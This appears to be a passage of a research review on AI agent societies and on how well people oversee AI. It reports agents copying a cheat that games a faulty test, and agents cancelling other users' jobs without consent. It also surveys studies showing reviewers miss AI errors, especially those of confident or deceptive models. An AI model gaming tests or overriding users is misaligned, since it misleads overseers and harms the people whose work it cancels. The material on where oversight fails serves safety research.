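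Catching the cheats only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat. Warnings from honest agents helped more, provided they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when nobody had yet accepted or rejected the cheat, compared with 82 per cent when the record already marked it as accepted.

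Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12 per cent. The spread evidently depends a lot on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

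It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Better alignment of each agent may therefore be enough to prevent this kind of failure. Vaid is cautious about ranking companies on this result because another team found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) describe a more general mechanism in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. Each agent is influenced by both its own leaning and the majority, and if the majority's influence is strong enough, a group can get stuck in a position that most of its members would not otherwise choose.

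### One agent each, or one for everyone?

The agents in those experiments had no users with competing demands. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each agent its own user, which is closer to the case of the two firms. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, they compared these teams with a single agent that served everyone.

In one setting, four to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, while the shared agent achieved 64 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent.

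Selfishness doesn't seem to be the main reason. Many agents did nothing, like the agents on Moltbook that ignored Li and colleagues' posts. As the teams grew from four members to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, which Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. That is a problem for judging agents by joint welfare alone, because the users whose jobs were cancelled would probably object.

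The best remedy varied with the setting. In the computing task, adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value let teams of four and eight beat the shared agent. A lead helped little when personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, because an agent often committed the group before reading the other agents' messages. Letting only a lead check out fixed 47 per cent of the failed Opus 5 runs, about the same as running them again (46 per cent). Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent.

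In a third setting, agents tried to book urgent patients into a full clinic. Clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The shared agent succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time without those instructions.

A shared agent has the advantage of having information about what everyone wants and no single user to favour. Rival firms are unlikely to accept one, and they may not agree on a lead either. A company can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, but Paliskara and colleagues point out that nobody may be able to appoint one when strangers' agents meet in a shared workspace. The owner of a booking site could still build in a rule, such as the check for unread messages, that applies to every agent using it.

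## Do people and AI work well enough together for human oversight?

Malone expects people to go on setting goals for AI and judging its results. Human oversight, in which people check, correct or stop what an AI system does, depends on how well they judge those results. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which a person and an AI system do a task together, which is slightly different from oversight.

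### Augmentation without synergy

A person and an AI working together achieve human augmentation if they do better than the person alone. CCI's researchers also use a stricter standard, human–AI synergy, which requires the pair to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. A weak chess player achieves augmentation by copying a strong program's moves, but synergy would require improving on them.

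Nagar and Malone's 2011 experiment on predictions found synergy. To see how common that is, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that measured the performance of people, AI and the combination separately and gave enough detail to calculate an effect size. These papers covered 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes, since many experiments had several conditions.

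Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so the team converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely scores typically spread), with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0 means no difference, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination did better than about 74 per cent of people working alone. But combinations did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So although AI usually helped people, it would have been better on average to let the stronger one work alone.

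The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combinations did better than people alone when people were the stronger partner (effect size 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). Combinations also did worse than the stronger partner alone on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (−0.27), and seemed to do better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images (0.19). The gain on creative tasks could be chance, since it rests on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

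Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that one research team ran with the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| **Identifying birds in images** | 81 | 73 | 90 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it can't tell and so overrule the AI in the wrong places. Arithmetic supports this. If people and the AI had made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right on about 95 per cent of the birds and 88 per cent of the hotel reviews. The bird teams came close to 95 per cent. The hotel teams fell far below 88 per cent and would have done better by always accepting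 the AI's answer.

In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Many plans for human oversight use the same arrangement.

### The evidence in late 2026

Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's generative models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since built a meta-analysis of generative AI that updates itself as new papers appear. On 26 October 2026 it contained 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and people working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people working with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

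That looks worse than the 2024 figure of −0.23, but the intervals overlap, and leaving out eight outlying experiments raises the newer figure to −0.20. It is safer to conclude only that generative AI has not made synergy typical.

Combinations with some division of labour, such as people and AI handling different parts of the task, showed more augmentation and more synergy. This fits Malone's "computers in the group". The earlier meta-analysis provided little evidence about division of labour, because only three of its experiments had assigned the parts in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues call the new finding exploratory, since experiments that divide the labour may differ from the others in many ways, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

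They also warn that the result on synergy comes from a small and perhaps unusual set of experiments, and that putting speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale doesn't make them equally valuable. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits for people, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers in English, so it probably lags well behind the newest models.

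Another limit of the analysis is that AI agents searched the literature, screened 15,495 records, read the papers that passed and extracted the numbers. An agent can miss a paper or misread an experiment, and an early error affects every later step. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check. They also had a model from a different company re-examine samples of the work. It agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. But the researchers point out that models from different families may make similar errors, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of accuracy.

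### How a better assistant can make a team worse

The same problem can arise between a person and an AI. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), another group based mainly at MIT, built a mathematical model of it in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In the model, a person has to choose between two answers. The person and the AI each have some clues, and the two sets may overlap.

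Suppose a doctor has five equally reliable clues about a lump. Three suggest that it is harmless and two suggest cancer. An AI has seen only the two that suggest cancer, so it advises cancer. If the doctor treats this advice as new evidence, the count becomes four to three for cancer, although nobody has learned anything. Kong and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. In their model, a person who makes it decides by the sign of

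*ℓ* = *ℓ*ₕ + *β ℓ*ₐ

Here *ℓ*ₕ measures how strongly the person's own clues favour one answer over the other, *ℓ*ₐ measures the same for the AI's clues, and *β* is how much the person trusts the AI. The sum doesn't adjust for overlap, so the person counts every shared clue twice. Someone who allowed for the overlap and gave the AI exactly the right weight would never do worse on average than either partner alone. So in the model, a team can only do worse than its better member because of how the person uses the information.

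According to Kong and colleagues' formula, a more accurate AI can make a team less accurate. In one example, a person reaches 80 per cent accuracy alone with ten equally informative clues and trusts the AI fully (*β* = 1). If the AI knows just one of those clues, it is about 60 per cent accurate alone, and the team reaches 79.2 per cent, slightly below the person's own accuracy. If the AI knows three of them, its accuracy rises to 68 per cent, but the team's falls to 78.6 per cent. The team would have reached 83 per cent if those three clues had been new to the person.

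Distrust can offset the mistake, because a person who discounts the AI's advice also discounts the clues it repeats. The right amount of trust therefore depends on how much the AI's clues overlap with the person's, as well as how good the AI is.

Kong and colleagues then applied the model to data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or a much weaker Llama model. The help raised accuracy by 21 points, but people trusted the AI too little, giving its information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and GPT-4o alone was more accurate than the people using it. People's information overlapped too little with the AI's to show how badly they neglect such overlap, so the claim that they double count shared information rests more on the mathematics and earlier psychology than on these data.

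Overlap also makes errors correlated, because two judges who rely on the same misleading clue will both be wrong. This is worse for a checker than a small loss of accuracy. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who makes a wrong diagnosis and takes the AI's agreement as confirmation.

### A poor team can still be a useful check

Neither meta-analysis measured oversight, and a low average score does not show whether a human check is worthwhile. Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024 that a rare error can have extremely serious consequences in settings such as radiology and bail decisions. It may then make sense to keep a person involved if that person reduces the number of those errors, even if the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average.

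Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of which would do serious damage. Without review, it is right 99.9 per cent of the time. A person who reviews every action stops five of the ten, but also blocks 2 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 200. The pair is right only 98 per cent of the time, so an experiment that counted correct decisions would show negative synergy. But if each damaging action costs $1 million and each mistaken block costs $1,000, the review cuts losses from $10 million to $5.2 million, not counting the reviewer's pay.

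All of that benefit comes from the five catches. A reviewer who caught none would add $200,000 in costs from mistaken blocks and might persuade everyone that the system was safe. The team studies give some reason to expect few catches when the AI is stronger than the reviewer, because people working with a stronger AI were bad at knowing when to overrule it. Vaccaro and colleagues don't draw this conclusion about oversight themselves, and their data mostly cover ordinary mistakes on set tasks. A reviewer who had more time, or who only had to notice that something looked odd, could do better. A reviewer facing an AI that hides its mistakes would probably do worse.

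Rare errors are also hard to catch because people stop looking after a long run of good work. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed regular AI users, one of whom described handing work over entirely once the system seemed to be doing a good job. They then had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed that something was wrong when a mistake caused a visible failure, but they often missed defects in code that passed its checks and felt confident anyway.

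### Supervising a stronger model

The most encouraging experiment on supervision is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people checked facts in 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time and individual people 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote of several people was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. Also giving these people the AI's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3 per cent, so the combination achieved synergy even though the AI was more accurate than individual people.

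People's accuracy depended heavily on what the AI showed them. Quotations and search results alone helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. When the AI added its reasoning and verdict, people did worse on the sentences it had got wrong. In a later round with more practised checkers, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were with no help.

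The method also relies on the AI's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences that no person would have checked because its confidence was above the cut-off. That may be acceptable for ordinary factual mistakes, but it is a serious gap if the purpose is to catch a model that is confidently wrong or deceptive.

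The gain does not carry over easily to other tasks either. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a similar division on questions that ranged from expert knowledge to detecting deception. The AI was about 19 percentage points more accurate than people, and adding people's answers raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9 per cent of the questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which questions those were.

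Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, directly measured how often people catch AI errors. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including possible lies by AI models and unsafe plans by AI agents. Without help, the majority answer of three people was right on 36.2 per cent of the items that Gemini got wrong. When Gemini split each task into parts and suggested answers to most of them, that figure fell to 21.8 per cent, even though people's overall accuracy rose from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent. Help from Anthropic's Sonnet, which offered three possible answers in random order, also lowered the share of Sonnet's errors that people corrected, from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent.

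Judged by overall accuracy alone, Gemini's help was a small success, but it was a setback for oversight because people's errors became more like the AI's. Shi and colleagues can't show that they assigned people to the conditions at random, so the help may not explain all of that change. The models were only about as accurate as the people. Much more accurate models would probably have left people even fewer errors to correct and given them more reason to defer.

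Results from earlier experiments in which people questioned a stronger model had seemed more encouraging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed one of these experiments and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models learn more. In one of the team's own experiments, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

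Debate is meant to help people who lack such knowledge. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters and non-experts as judges, who were reading about unfamiliar science and technology. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

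Debate therefore helped, though guessing between two answers would have scored 50 per cent. Groups did somewhat better. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of several judges and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, which still left about a third of the answers wrong. Judges gained nothing more from discussing the debate with one another after reading it.
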